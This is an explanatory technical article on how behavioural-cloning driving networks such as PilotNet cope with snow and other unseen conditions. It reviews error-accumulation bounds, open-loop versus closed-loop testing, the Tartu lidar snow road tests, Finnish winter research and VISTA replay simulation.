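# Snow and other unseen weather as a test of behavioural-cloning driving models

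## Behavioural cloning and what snow changes for a driving model

Behavioural cloning trains a computer to drive by copying people. Engineers record a car's sensor data while a person drives, along with the person's actions at each moment. They then adjust a neural network until it outputs nearly the same actions when given the same sensor data. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the driver's actions as the correct answers. The network receives no rules of the road and no definition of a lane, so its driving depends heavily on the recordings, most of which are usually made in ordinary weather. Researchers therefore test how far such a model generalises by running it in weather missing from its training data, with snow as the clearest case.

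Most cloned driving models are end-to-end, meaning that a neural network maps sensor input directly to steering or a planned path. Conventional systems are modular and use separate software for perception, localisation, planning and control. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that engineers can trace a modular system's failure to the part at fault, such as a detector that missed a car. An end-to-end network offers few intermediate outputs to inspect, so if the car leaves a snowy road, the reason is hard to find. Engineers learn much of what they know about the network's limits by testing it as a whole.

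### The PilotNet design

Dean Pomerleau built the first well-known system of this kind, ALVINN, in 1989. The chip company NVIDIA revived the approach with a much larger network, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the network.

Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. The team expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight has the value zero instead of an infinite radius. Left turns are negative and right turns are positive. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, with most of the road data coming from central New Jersey. To teach lane following, they kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane and sampled the video at ten frames per second. They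 also included a higher proportion of curves than occurred in the original driving, so that the network would not become biased towards driving straight.

The network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. A normalisation layer rescales the image, five convolutional layers extract visual patterns from it, and three fully connected layers turn those patterns into a single number, the proposed 1/r. Training changes the parameters so as to reduce the mean squared error

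MSE = (1/N) Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the human's steering command for image i, ŝᵢ is the network's, and N is the number of images. Once trained, the network steers from the centre camera alone.

On a typical drive from the team's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. For its simulator tests, the team counted six seconds for each human takeover, and at that rate 98% amounts to one takeover every five minutes. The network controlled only the steering, while the test car's adaptive cruise control set the speed (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*). That division matters a good deal on a slippery road.

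### Why small errors add up

During training, the model learns from each image separately, but when it drives, its steering affects the next image. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the car nearer the edge of the lane, where the human driver seldom was. The model has fewer examples of that position, so it is more likely to make a larger error and move the car further from the situations in the recordings.

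NVIDIA's engineers met the problem on a bicycle path near their office, where their small test robot would follow the path for a few tens of metres and then drift off it. They had already added images shifted sideways, paired with steering back to the centre, and suspected that the network could recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. After they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path. DAVE-2's training set includes both kinds of altered image, each paired with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

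There is a classical bound on how bad the accumulation can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take it from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a drive has T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert's own driving produces. If J stands for the expected total cost of a drive, then

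J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The expected number of spoiled steps can grow with the square of the drive's length because one mistake can spoil every step after it. Suppose a car drives for ten steps with a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake at each. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the car never recovers from its first mistake, a first mistake at step one spoils ten steps, one at step two spoils nine, and so on down to one. Those numbers add up to 55, and multiplying by 0.01 gives an expected total of at most 0.55 spoiled steps. For twenty steps the same calculation gives 2.1, nearly four times as many for a drive twice as long.

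| Steps (T), with ε = 0.01 | Each mistake costs one step | No recovery after the first mistake (at most) | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |

In the last row the bound equals the maximum possible total for a hundred steps, so from there on it rules nothing out. DAVE-2 processes 30 images a second, so it reaches a hundred in just over three seconds. The bound is therefore useless for predicting how far a real car will go. It does show the pattern of growth in the worst case, and Ross and colleagues note that some problems do behave this badly. PilotNet's training error can't be used in the formula either, because ε counts wrong actions while PilotNet's error is an average of squared steering differences.

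The model's total error grows linearly with the length of the drive if an expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps and the model's error rate is low in the situations its own driving creates. Ross and colleagues proposed the DAgger algorithm to achieve that low rate. The model drives, an expert supplies the correct action at each point, and engineers add these examples to the training data and train the model again. DAgger works well in a racing game, but using it with a full-sized car means letting a partly trained model make mistakes on a road.

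More recently, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the total error of plain behavioural cloning can grow only linearly with the number of steps, even without such expert corrections. The proof assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a family of models that contains the expert's exact behaviour, one policy used at every step, and training with logarithmic loss, which penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Human drivers do not fit the first assumption very well (NVIDIA's wandered about the lane centre with a standard deviation of some 20 centimetres), and the paper finds that quadratic growth can return when experts vary. More importantly for snow, the demonstrations come from the same environment in which the model later acts. An ε measured on summer roads therefore gives no guarantee about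 ε on snowy ones, where it has to be measured again.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the model's outputs with recorded human driving without letting the model drive. A closed-loop test puts the model in control, on a road or in a simulator, so its errors change what it sees next. Open-loop tests are cheap and safe, and one recording of a snowy drive can be used to test any number of models. But every frame in that recording shows the road from where a human driver put the car, not from where the model's errors would have taken it. Mean squared error can also be the same for models that would drive differently. A model that steers one degree too far left and one degree too far right on alternate frames has the same mean squared error as one that always steers one degree too far right, but the first might only weave a little while the second leaves the lane.

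*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) measured how closely a model's prediction error on recorded drives matches its driving performance. The researchers trained 45 steering models for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested them both ways in a town and weather absent from the training data. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives with deliberately disturbed steering, and to 0.77 when they used side-facing cameras as well as the front one. We would expect this if errors accumulate, since those recordings contain views from off the ideal path. Two models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its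 trips while the other crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn or taking it in the wrong direction.

Newer networks show the same disagreement between open-loop error and driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison in CARLA with 82 models and 36 longer routes. Two open-loop measures that had correlations of about 0.65 with driving performance in the 2018 study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier study looked at completed trips and let the network control only the steering. The 2025 paper's best measure, which gives extra weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached a correlation of 0.69 in the main simulator test, leaving about half of the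 variation between models unexplained. A low steering error on snowy recordings is therefore weak evidence that a model would keep a car on a snowy road.

Closed-loop tests can also mislead when they run on altered images. NVIDIA's simulator plays back real video and warps each frame to show the view from wherever the model has steered the virtual car. The 2016 version counted an intervention when the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. In mid-2019 the simulator scores kept improving while the real car became less stable. The engineers found that their networks had begun to steer by the distortions that warping creates, for example in lamp posts, instead of by the road, and these distortions are absent in real driving.

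Closed-loop performance in a real car is usually measured by distance per intervention, which is the distance driven divided by the number of times the safety driver had to take over. Bojarski and colleagues report about 10 kilometres on a New Jersey highway for early PilotNet and about 500 kilometres on highways for the best version of 2020. This measure depends heavily on the choice of road, and the later figure leaves out places where highways split or merge.

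### What snow changes

Snow can change how the scene looks, what the sensors return, and what the right action is. A test may cover only one of these changes.

Snow most obviously changes how the scene looks. Bojarski and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected PilotNet's path. On a narrow road without markings, it was the boundary between grass and pavement; on a residential street, the lower parts of parked cars; and at a busy intersection, the painted lines running in the direction of travel. Snow can cover the paint and make the road and verge the same white. PilotNet did drive along a snowy New Jersey road in 2018, and its developers said it did "a credible job", but they gave no figure. Snow was hardly unseen weather for PilotNet, since the team's recordings already included snowy conditions in 2016.

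Snow can cause faulty sensor readings even where the lane is still visible. Falling flakes cross the camera image, and slush can cover the lens. Lidar, which measures distance and reflectivity with a laser, may pick up reflections from flakes in the air, and snow-covered ground can reflect the beam differently from bare asphalt.

Snow also reduces tyre grip, so a driver should go more slowly, brake earlier and turn more gently. A model that perfectly reproduced summer driving would therefore drive badly on snow. The same steering angle may also produce a different path, because the path depends partly on the road surface. This is one reason NVIDIA later had PilotNet output a desired trajectory for a separate controller to follow. The change simplifies the network's task, but the controller still has to account for the reduced grip.

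A test that gives a model images and checks only its steering can measure how the model responds to the look of the scene and to sensor faults visible in the image, such as snowflakes or a smeared lens. It cannot show whether the model would slow down or whether the car would go where its wheels pointed. A drive on a real snowy road, as in an experiment in Estonia, combines all three changes, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a failure.

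Researchers choose snow for practical reasons. They can be fairly sure that a model trained on summer recordings has never seen it. People recognise snow immediately, unlike a slightly lower sun. Human drivers can also cope with it, so a model's failure on a passable winter road cannot be explained by the task being impossible.

In such studies, conditions are "nominal" when the researchers assume the training data covers them. Inputs are "out-of-distribution" when they differ from that data so much that the model's performance may not carry over. Both terms depend on the training data, not on how hard the weather is for a person. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, NVIDIA's team tuned PilotNet on the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. New fencing and banners around the course then made it stray from its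 lanes until the team retrained it with new recordings.

Researchers disagree about where nominal conditions end. The 2018 CARLA comparison, for example, treated soft rain at sunset as unseen weather for models trained in heavy rain at noon and under a clear sunset. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes the new weathers in CARLA's original benchmark as derivatives of those seen in training.

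## Tests on snowy roads with a real car

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia trained networks on snow-free driving recorded between May and October, then let them steer a real car along a snow-covered rally road. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) mainly tests whether a lidar can replace the camera as the input to a behavioural-cloning model. The researchers also ran the same lidar networks on that road in autumn, which provides a baseline for the snow result.

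### The Tartu experiment

The team used an Ouster lidar that outputs images with three channels. Intensity is how much of the sensor's own laser light returns from each point, depth is the distance to that point, and ambient radiation is the infrared light already in the scene, which depends heavily on the sun. The researchers cropped the lidar and camera images to the 90 degrees in front of the car and removed everything above the horizon. They then shrank the camera images to the size of the lidar images so that a slightly modified PilotNet could learn from either sensor.

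The network outputs a steering-wheel angle. The team trained it to minimise the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between its angle and the human driver's. Repeating the training can produce a network that drives differently, so the team trained three networks for each sensor. The lidar networks are called v1, v2 and v3.

The training recordings cover about 460 km, mostly on narrow gravel roads from Rally Estonia. Another 80 km of recordings were used for validation, and training stopped when the error on them had not improved for ten passes through the training data. The car drove the test route, a 4.3 km section near Elva, in both directions. None of the training recordings came from that route, but about 48 km of the validation recordings came from the same rally stage, always without snow, so the route influenced when training stopped. If this affected the results,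 it probably favoured the autumn runs.

The networks steered the car but did not control its speed. At each point on the route, the car drove at 80% of the speed a human driver had used there in an earlier recording, because full speed was too dangerous with the weaker networks. The snow test therefore does not show whether the networks would have slowed down.

Driving more slowly than the human did is also a departure from the training data. In *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) used miniature cars a tenth of full size to show that networks trained on fast driving could not drive slowly, and vice versa. To allow for delays, a driver has to begin a turn early, by a distance equal to the delay multiplied by the speed. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is 2.2 metres at 40 km/h and 1.8 metres at 32 km/h, so the same view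 of a bend calls for different steering at the two speeds. The Tartu team reduced the speed in every season, so the lower speed alone can't explain the difference between autumn and snow. But slipping tyres also require a driver to act earlier, and this effect would be worse on snow.

The autumn runs took place in the last week of November 2021 and the snow runs in the first week of February 2022. The safety driver took over by forcing the steering wheel whenever he or she saw too great a danger to the car or its passengers. The researchers left out takeovers at intersections and for oncoming traffic. They also measured the car's average distance from the path of a human driver, using satellite positioning accurate to centimetres, and the share of time the car was more than a metre from that path. A further measure, called whiteness, describes how jerky the steering is:

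W = √[(1/D) Σ (δPᵢ/δt)²]

Here δPᵢ is the change in the network's steering angle from one decision to the next, δt is the time between decisions, and D is the number of decisions. A higher value means the steering commands are less smooth.

### Takeovers in autumn and on snow

| Lidar network | Session | Takeovers | Metres per intervention | Mean distance from human path | Time over 1 m away | Whiteness |
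|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Autumn | 2 | 4,221 | 0.22 m | 0.42% | 23.0°/s |
| v2 | Autumn | 2 | 4,233 | 0.24 m | 0.98% | 17.7°/s |
| v3 | Autumn | 3 | 2,811 | 0.25 m | 2.18% | 18.8°/s |
| v1 | Snow | 19 | 425 | 0.24 m | 0.94% | 38.4°/s |
| v2 | Snow | 22 | 364 | 0.28 m | 3.10% | 38.7°/s |
| v3 | Snow | 34 | 226 | 0.26 m | 1.64% | 42.2°/s |

Together the three networks needed 7 takeovers in 25.3 km in autumn and 75 in 23.8 km on snow, or one every 3,620 metres in autumn and one every 317 metres on snow. Takeovers were about eleven times as frequent on snow. At roughly 25 km/h, the average speed of the group's later runs at Elva, that would be one takeover about every 45 seconds.

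Seven is a small number, and another autumn session might easily have produced four or twelve. A Poisson model gives a rough idea of this uncertainty. It assumes that takeovers happen independently of one another and at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, so that the probability of n takeovers in d kilometres is

P(n) = e^(−λd) (λd)ⁿ / n!

The 95% interval contains the values of λ that give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

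| Session | Distance | Takeovers | Takeovers per km (95% interval) | Metres per intervention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 25.3 km | 7 | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.57) | 3,620 (1,760 to 9,000) |
| Snow | 23.8 km | 75 | 3.2 (2.5 to 4.0) | 317 (253 to 403) |

Under the same model, if the two rates were equal, the 82 takeovers should have split between the sessions roughly in proportion to the distances driven. The actual split is compatible with a rate on snow between 5.3 and 29 times the autumn rate. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the autumn count.

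The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the assumptions are doubtful. Takeovers on snow clustered in certain places, and all three networks learned from the same recordings and drove the same road, so they may well have failed at the same spots. The networks also seem to differ in ability. If all three had the same takeover rate on snow, counts as uneven as 19, 22 and 34 would occur only about one time in twenty. More importantly, there was only one autumn session and one snow session, so these counts can't be used to estimate how much the result would change with fresh powder, packed ice or a different safety driver.

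Another Tartu experiment gives some idea of how much repeated runs vary. Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, tested camera networks on a 4.3 km section of road at Elva in September 2022, without snow. They compared networks that output a steering angle directly with energy-based ones, which score many possible angles and choose the one with the lowest score. The energy-based method brought no clear benefit: its basic version averaged 2.3 takeovers per run, and a plain network trained on mean absolute error averaged 1.7. One of the other networks needed 1, 7 and 1 takeovers on its three runs. The scatter across all eighteen published runs is only slightly greater than a Poisson model predicts, but the team had discarded the worst of four runs for each network to allow for unfamiliar weather, such as strong sun, and variation in the safety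 driver.

Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between autumn and snow. The three networks needed takeovers 9.9, 11.6 and 12.4 times as often on snow as in autumn, and even the best network on snow needed them more than six times as often as the worst in autumn. The size of the effect is less certain, because the elevenfold figure comes from two sessions on one road.

Darkness was also missing from the training data. In November, v2 drove the route twice at night and needed 8 takeovers the first time and 3 the second, a total of 11 in 16.6 km. It needed only 2 in 17.0 km over two daytime runs. The drop in performance at night therefore seems larger than Tampuu and colleagues suggest when they call it minimal. The cause is not obvious, because a lidar supplies its own light, but the network may have relied partly on the ambient channel, which changes at night.

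### Why distance from the human path barely changed

On snow the networks stayed almost as close to the human's path as in autumn. The average distance was 0.22 to 0.25 metres in autumn and 0.24 to 0.28 metres on snow. For v3, takeovers rose from 3 to 34, although the share of time it spent more than a metre from that path fell from 2.18% to 1.64%. The car's position alone is therefore a poor measure of how much snow affected the driving.

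The safety driver is a large part of the explanation. When the network is about to leave the road, the driver steers the car back before it gets far, so the short stretch before each takeover barely affects an average over eight kilometres. If v3 had been a full metre off the path, instead of a quarter of a metre, for the last ten metres before each of its 34 takeovers, the average would have risen by about three centimetres (34 × 10 × 0.75 = 255, divided by 7,699 metres).

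Position is a poor measure of driving quality in good weather too. One lidar network trained on two recordings of the test route drove it in autumn without a takeover, but spent 4.38% of the time more than a metre from the human's path, a larger share than any network on snow. Across 17 test runs, this share had almost no correlation with distance per intervention (−0.06), while the average distance from the path had a correlation of −0.56. In road tests with a safety driver, the number of takeovers is therefore the better main measure, with position as a supplement.

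Takeovers depend on the safety driver's judgement. A driver who knows that a narrow snowy road is slippery may take over sooner than in autumn, so part of the elevenfold increase could reflect extra caution. Whiteness offers a partial check because it measures the network's own commands. It rose by a factor of 1.7 for v1 and about 2.2 for v2 and v3, so the steering did become more erratic on snow.

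### Open fields and forest

On snow, the networks drove reasonably well through forest and along a stretch with roadside bushes, but could not stay on the road between open fields. In a blog post also titled *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu adds that a map of one winter run shows only one takeover in the forest.

He suggests that snow reflects laser light differently from gravel and vegetation, so the intensity channel differs from the training data. The network then has to depend on the depth channel. In a forest, depth shows the trees on both sides and the gap between them. In an open field, depth shows little except flat ground, and a snow-covered road is as smooth as the field beside it.

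This explanation fits the pattern, but another result from the same experiment makes it less convincing. The team also trained networks on one channel at a time and tested them in November. The network with intensity alone drove 4,223 metres per intervention, about as well as those with all three channels. The one with depth alone managed 76 metres before the team stopped the run, and it had trouble even in the forest. Depth is therefore unlikely to explain why the networks coped with the forest in winter.

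The intensity images may have helped there as well. Tampuu and colleagues observe that in this channel the road surface looks very different in winter, but the vegetation looks surprisingly similar, even after the leaves have fallen. A network could therefore still have steered by the trees in the forest, while in a field it would have had neither trees nor a familiar road to steer by. The team did not test single-channel networks on snow, which could have separated the two explanations.

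How similar images look to a person is a poor guide to how a network will drive. *General-Purpose Deep Learning Detection and Segmentation Models for Images* describes images from this type of lidar as almost unchanged across seasons, with unpaved roads looking much the same in summer, under snow and in light rain. Before the tests, the Tartu researchers also thought the depth images might stay close to the variety already in the training data, but they warned that nobody could tell by eye how far out-of-distribution snow would be for a lidar network. On the road, it was far enough to affect the driving a great deal.

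### The missing camera result

The experiment was meant to compare lidar with cameras, but it failed to do so on snow. The code that ran the camera networks in the car lacked a parameter, so the networks received images with red and blue swapped. The team noticed the error too late to fix it for the November or February sessions. The camera networks steered off the road immediately on snow, and the paper gives no distances for them.

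The red-blue swap was probably not the main cause. In November the three camera networks had the same fault and still drove 665 to 744 metres per intervention. In May 2022, with the colours corrected, they drove 1,199 to 4,232 metres, so the fault seems to have made them clearly worse, although the weather also differed. The swap should matter less in a snowy scene, because grey and white pixels have equal amounts of red and blue and look the same after it. The researchers expected that correct colours would have made little difference on snow, which is reasonable but can't be confirmed without another run.

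The 2023 journal version of *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* repeats the driving figures without change. It adds that the camera networks failed to generalise to snowy roads and drove off them immediately. This sounds like a finished comparison, but the article still says that the cameras had correct input only in spring 2022. It also concludes that the stability of lidar images allowed the lidar networks to perform in winter without winter training data. Those networks covered most of the route, but with a takeover every 317 metres they were far from driving it on their own.

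### Moving the lidar did as much harm as snow

Before the May session, someone had moved the lidar from the centre of the car's roof to the front. The researchers tried to compensate by using a different part of the image, but the networks still drove badly. The move allows an unplanned comparison.

| Lidar network | Autumn | Snow | Spring, lidar moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 4,221 m | 425 m | 436 m |
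| v2 | 4,233 m | 364 m | 481 m |
| v3 | 2,811 m | 226 m | 252 m |

All figures are metres per intervention. There was no snow in May, and the researchers considered early spring close to the training conditions. Moving the lidar between the middle and the front of the roof harmed the networks' driving about as much as a winter landscape did, though a human driver would hardly notice the change. The comparison is imperfect because the team never tested the networks in spring with the lidar in its original place.

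The car also took up a noticeably different position on the road and had trouble with certain turns when the researchers shifted the cropped area by just one pixel to the left or right. The image is 258 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, so one pixel is about a third of a degree, or 12 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. A steady bias of that size can add up over many steps.

These findings make the snow result harder to interpret. The network did eleven times worse on snow, perhaps because snow is a particularly difficult change, or perhaps because almost any change would have done similar damage to a network this sensitive. The result with the moved lidar suggests the second explanation. It also raises a doubt about the snow runs, which took place about ten weeks after the autumn ones. The team reports no change to the sensor between those sessions, but it did not repeat an ordinary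 run in February to confirm that the lidar still pointed in exactly the same direction.

Other groups can't easily check the result with their own networks. The Tartu researchers told the journal's reviewers of *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* that they had found no published tests on similar roads to compare their distances with. They also said that most driving networks depend too heavily on sensor placement to perform well in a different car. The one outside system they installed, a commercial driver-assistance device from comma.ai, failed to take most of the turns, apparently because it could not detect the road's edges in narrow, sharp bends.

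### Predicting takeovers from recordings

Because road tests are slow and risky, the team also asked whether open-loop tests could have predicted the results. For each of 17 runs, they took recordings of humans driving the same route in a similar season with the same sensor arrangement. They calculated the network's mean steering error and the whiteness of its commands on those recordings, then compared both with its distance per intervention on the road.

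The correlation with distance was −0.76 for steering error and −0.72 for whiteness, so larger errors and jerkier commands went with shorter distances. Adding the two measures gave −0.82, but the improvement over steering error alone could easily be due to chance. Whiteness can be calculated without knowing the correct steering. The researchers had noticed in the car that the wheel often began to shake before a takeover, as if the network were responding differently to nearly identical images. A network that always steered straight ahead would have perfect whiteness and be useless, so the measure only helps to choose between networks that can already drive.

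These correlations look much stronger than the 0.39 that the 2018 CARLA comparison found for squared steering error among its better models, partly because of the choice of runs. Eight of the 17 runs had input damaged by swapped colours or a moved lidar. All eight had steering errors above 6.8 degrees and drove less than 1,200 metres per intervention. The other nine had errors below 6.8 degrees, and all but one drove more than 2,000 metres per intervention. An open-loop test can evidently detect damaged input, but choosing between networks with undamaged input is harder. Among the nine undamaged runs, the correlation for steering error is about −0.71, and it weakens to about −0.42 without the lidar network that had trained on the test route.

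The sample is also smaller than it appears, because the 17 runs involve only eight networks. One of them, v2, appears twice with the same open-loop scores, although it needed two takeovers on one day and none on the next. For the two runs without takeovers, the researchers had to make up a distance and chose 10 km. The comparison of whiteness across sensors is also doubtful, because the lidar networks made ten decisions a second and the camera networks thirty. If both jumped by one degree at every decision, whiteness would be 10 degrees per second for lidar and 30 for the camera.

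None of the 17 runs took place on snow. The team had recorded a human driving the route in late January 2022 so that it could calculate winter scores, but the published list contains only autumn and spring runs. The figures of −0.76 and −0.72 are therefore not direct evidence of whether an open-loop test on snowy recordings would predict how well a model drives on snow.

### Finnish winter research and DAVE-2 in snow

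The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute (FGI) had tested end-to-end steering for winter roads before the Tartu experiment, but its networks' training data included snow. For *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions*, Maanpää, Taher and colleagues (2020) collected 28 hours of driving in southern Finland and Lapland, 52% of it in winter conditions. They trained four networks based on PilotNet: one with a camera, one with a lidar and two that combined the sensors. One of the combined networks had an extra component that learned how much weight to give each feature from each sensor.

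The open-loop test used 30 minutes of driving. Six minutes were on asphalt with snow and slush, and five were on a gravel road completely covered with snow. The root-mean-square steering error was 7.2 degrees with the camera, 7.3 with the lidar, and 6.8 and 6.0 with the two combinations. Combining sensors appears to help, but these figures average over all four roads, so they don't show how any network did on the snowy ones.

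The researchers counted takeovers only in clear, sunny weather in March 2020. On 9.5 km of winding asphalt with unclear lane markings, the camera network needed 21 takeovers and the lidar network 14. The elaborate combination of the two needed 20, although it had the lowest open-loop error. The low sun had overexposed the camera images and caused lens flares, which were rare in the training data, while winter driving was well represented. The tests on winter roads appear only in a video, partly with earlier versions of the networks and without a count of takeovers. They show that a network with plenty of winter training can steer on a winter road for at least the length of a video clip, but not how a summer-trained network would do.

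There is even less evidence about DAVE-2. Maanpää and colleagues mention NVIDIA footage of the network steering on a gravel road, in rain and in light snow, but they give no distance or number of takeovers for the snowy part. DAVE-2's training data also included snow, so the snowy footage does not test it in unseen weather.

FGI later studied road grip in winter, which the Tartu test left out. *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* (2024) describes a network that combines images from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a lidar to estimate the grip at each point on the road ahead. The team trained and tested it on 37 hours of driving in bad weather, and combining the sensors gave better estimates than using the camera alone. A separate controller could use such a map to slow the car before an icy patch, but the network does not steer.

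The institute took this work to Lapland in January 2026 with the research centre VTT and Lapland University of Applied Sciences. *Robottiautot selvisivät Lapin talvitestistä* (2026), a press release from Maanmittauslaitos, the Finnish land survey to which FGI belongs, reports that the partners tested slipperiness detection and a way of locating the car on a detailed map without satellites. It states that every technology passed but gives no measurements. The release describes separate components rather than a network that turns images into steering.

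## Replaying recorded roads while changing season, weather and light

Recorded snowy drives are easier to reuse than the Tartu road test, but in an open-loop test on them, the model sees the road only from where the human drove. VISTA, a simulator developed at MIT, partly removes this restriction by redrawing the recorded images as the model steers. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) used it in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* to compare how snow, darkness, town streets and other changes affect the same networks.

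### How VISTA turns a recording into a drive

*Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simulator for camera images. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added lidar and event cameras, which register changes in brightness.

At each step, VISTA moves a virtual car according to the model's command. It finds the recorded frame taken closest to the car's new position, projects that frame into three dimensions and redraws the scene from the virtual car's viewpoint. The model then steers from the new image, so the test is closed-loop, although the car has to stay close to the recorded path. *VISTA 2.0* counts a crash when the car is more than two metres from that path. The snow in such a test was filmed by a real camera, whereas the CARLA simulator renders its weather.

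VISTA also generates training data. It places the virtual car off-centre or at an angle, and a control program that knows the car's exact position supplies the correct steering. The model learns to reproduce that steering from the image alone. Amini and colleagues compared a network trained this way with one trained on human steering, using daytime camera recordings. The network trained on human steering had about a fifth of the VISTA network's open-loop squared error, but it crashed in 8% of simulated drives, compared with 0.2% for the VISTA network. When the researchers started a real car up to two metres off-centre or turned by up to 30 degrees, the network trained on human steering recovered 27% of the time and the VISTA network 90%.

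This training makes failures on snow easier to interpret. A network trained to return to its lane is less likely to fail just because it has reached an unfamiliar position, so the road's changed appearance is a more likely cause. The Tartu networks were not trained this way.

Scenes from replay simulators still contain obvious artefacts, according to the survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024). Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023) found in *Drive Anywhere* that one of their networks had learned to use them. When the virtual car strays far from the lane centre, the recording doesn't cover the edge of the view, so the simulator fills the gap with black pixels. The network used these pixels as a sign that it had to steer back. Real roads don't provide this cue, just as they don't contain the distorted lamp posts seen in NVIDIA's simulator.

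### Counting the changes between two conditions

Mallak and Maalouf describe each driving condition by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and agents (cars or animals on the road). They write these as a tag. RSuDDC means rural, summer, dry, day and cars, and RWSDC means rural, winter, snow, day and cars. The distance between two conditions e and e′ is the number of factors on which they differ:

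d(e, e′) = Σ 1[eᵢ ≠ e′ᵢ]

The term 1[eᵢ ≠ e′ᵢ] equals 1 if factor i differs and 0 otherwise. From RSuDDC to RWSDC, the season changes from summer to winter and the weather from dry to snow, while the scene, time and agents stay the same, so the distance is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. Replacing the cars with animals gives RWSDA, at a distance of 3 from RSuDDC. The researchers call a test a k-factor shift if it differs from the training conditions on exactly k factors.

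Most of the networks learned from 14 recordings of rural summer days. The researchers trained three of them from scratch: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. They also used foundation models, which are large networks that other developers had already trained on very large general collections of images. DINO learned from images alone, CLIP learned from images and their captions, and BLIP-2 connects an image network to a language model. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only small transformers to convert their description of each patch into driving commands.

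The table gives the results for BLIP-2. Its last two columns show how many factors differ from a summer training set and from a snowy one.

| Condition | Tag | BLIP-2 success | Changes from RSuDDC | Changes from RWSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer, dry day, cars | RSuDDC | 100.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Rural autumn, dry day, cars | RFDDC | 96.6% | 1 | 2 |
| Rural spring, dry day, cars | RSpDDC | 98.2% | 1 | 2 |
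| Rural summer, dry day, animals | RSuDDA | 97.3% | 1 | 3 |
| Rural summer, dry night, cars | RSuDNC | 92.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Urban summer, dry day, cars | USuDDC | 60.6% | 1 | 3 |
| Rural autumn, dry day, animals | RFDDA | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Rural spring, dry day, animals | RSpDDA | 99.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Rural summer, dry night, animals | RSuDNA | 86.2% | 2 | 4 |
| Rural winter, snowy day, cars | RWSDC | 99.1% | 2 | 0 |
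| Urban summer, dry day, animals | USuDDA | 63.6% | 2 | 4 |
| Urban summer, dry night, cars | USuDNC | 84.8% | 2 | 4 |
| Urban summer, rainy day, cars | USuRDC | 80.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Rural winter, snowy day, animals | RWSDA | 98.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Urban summer, dry night, animals | USuDNA | 86.0% | 3 | 5 |
| Urban summer, rainy day, animals | USuRDA | 84.8% | 3 | 4 |

The number of changed factors poorly predicts a test's difficulty. Winter snow differs from the training set on two factors and lowered the BLIP-2 network's performance by less than one percentage point, while a dry summer day in town differs on one and lowered it by 39 points. The network's average rises from 87.6% with two changes to 89.8% with three, mainly because only the two-change tests include dry daytime driving in town.

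### Results by network and by factor

Averaged over the fifteen conditions outside the training set, the fully connected network scored 36.9%, the convolutional network 40.4% and the vision transformer 57.2%. Models using foundation-model features averaged 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. A transformer that received 16 frames at a time averaged 49.2%, so giving the model a short history of the drive did not help, at least in this form.

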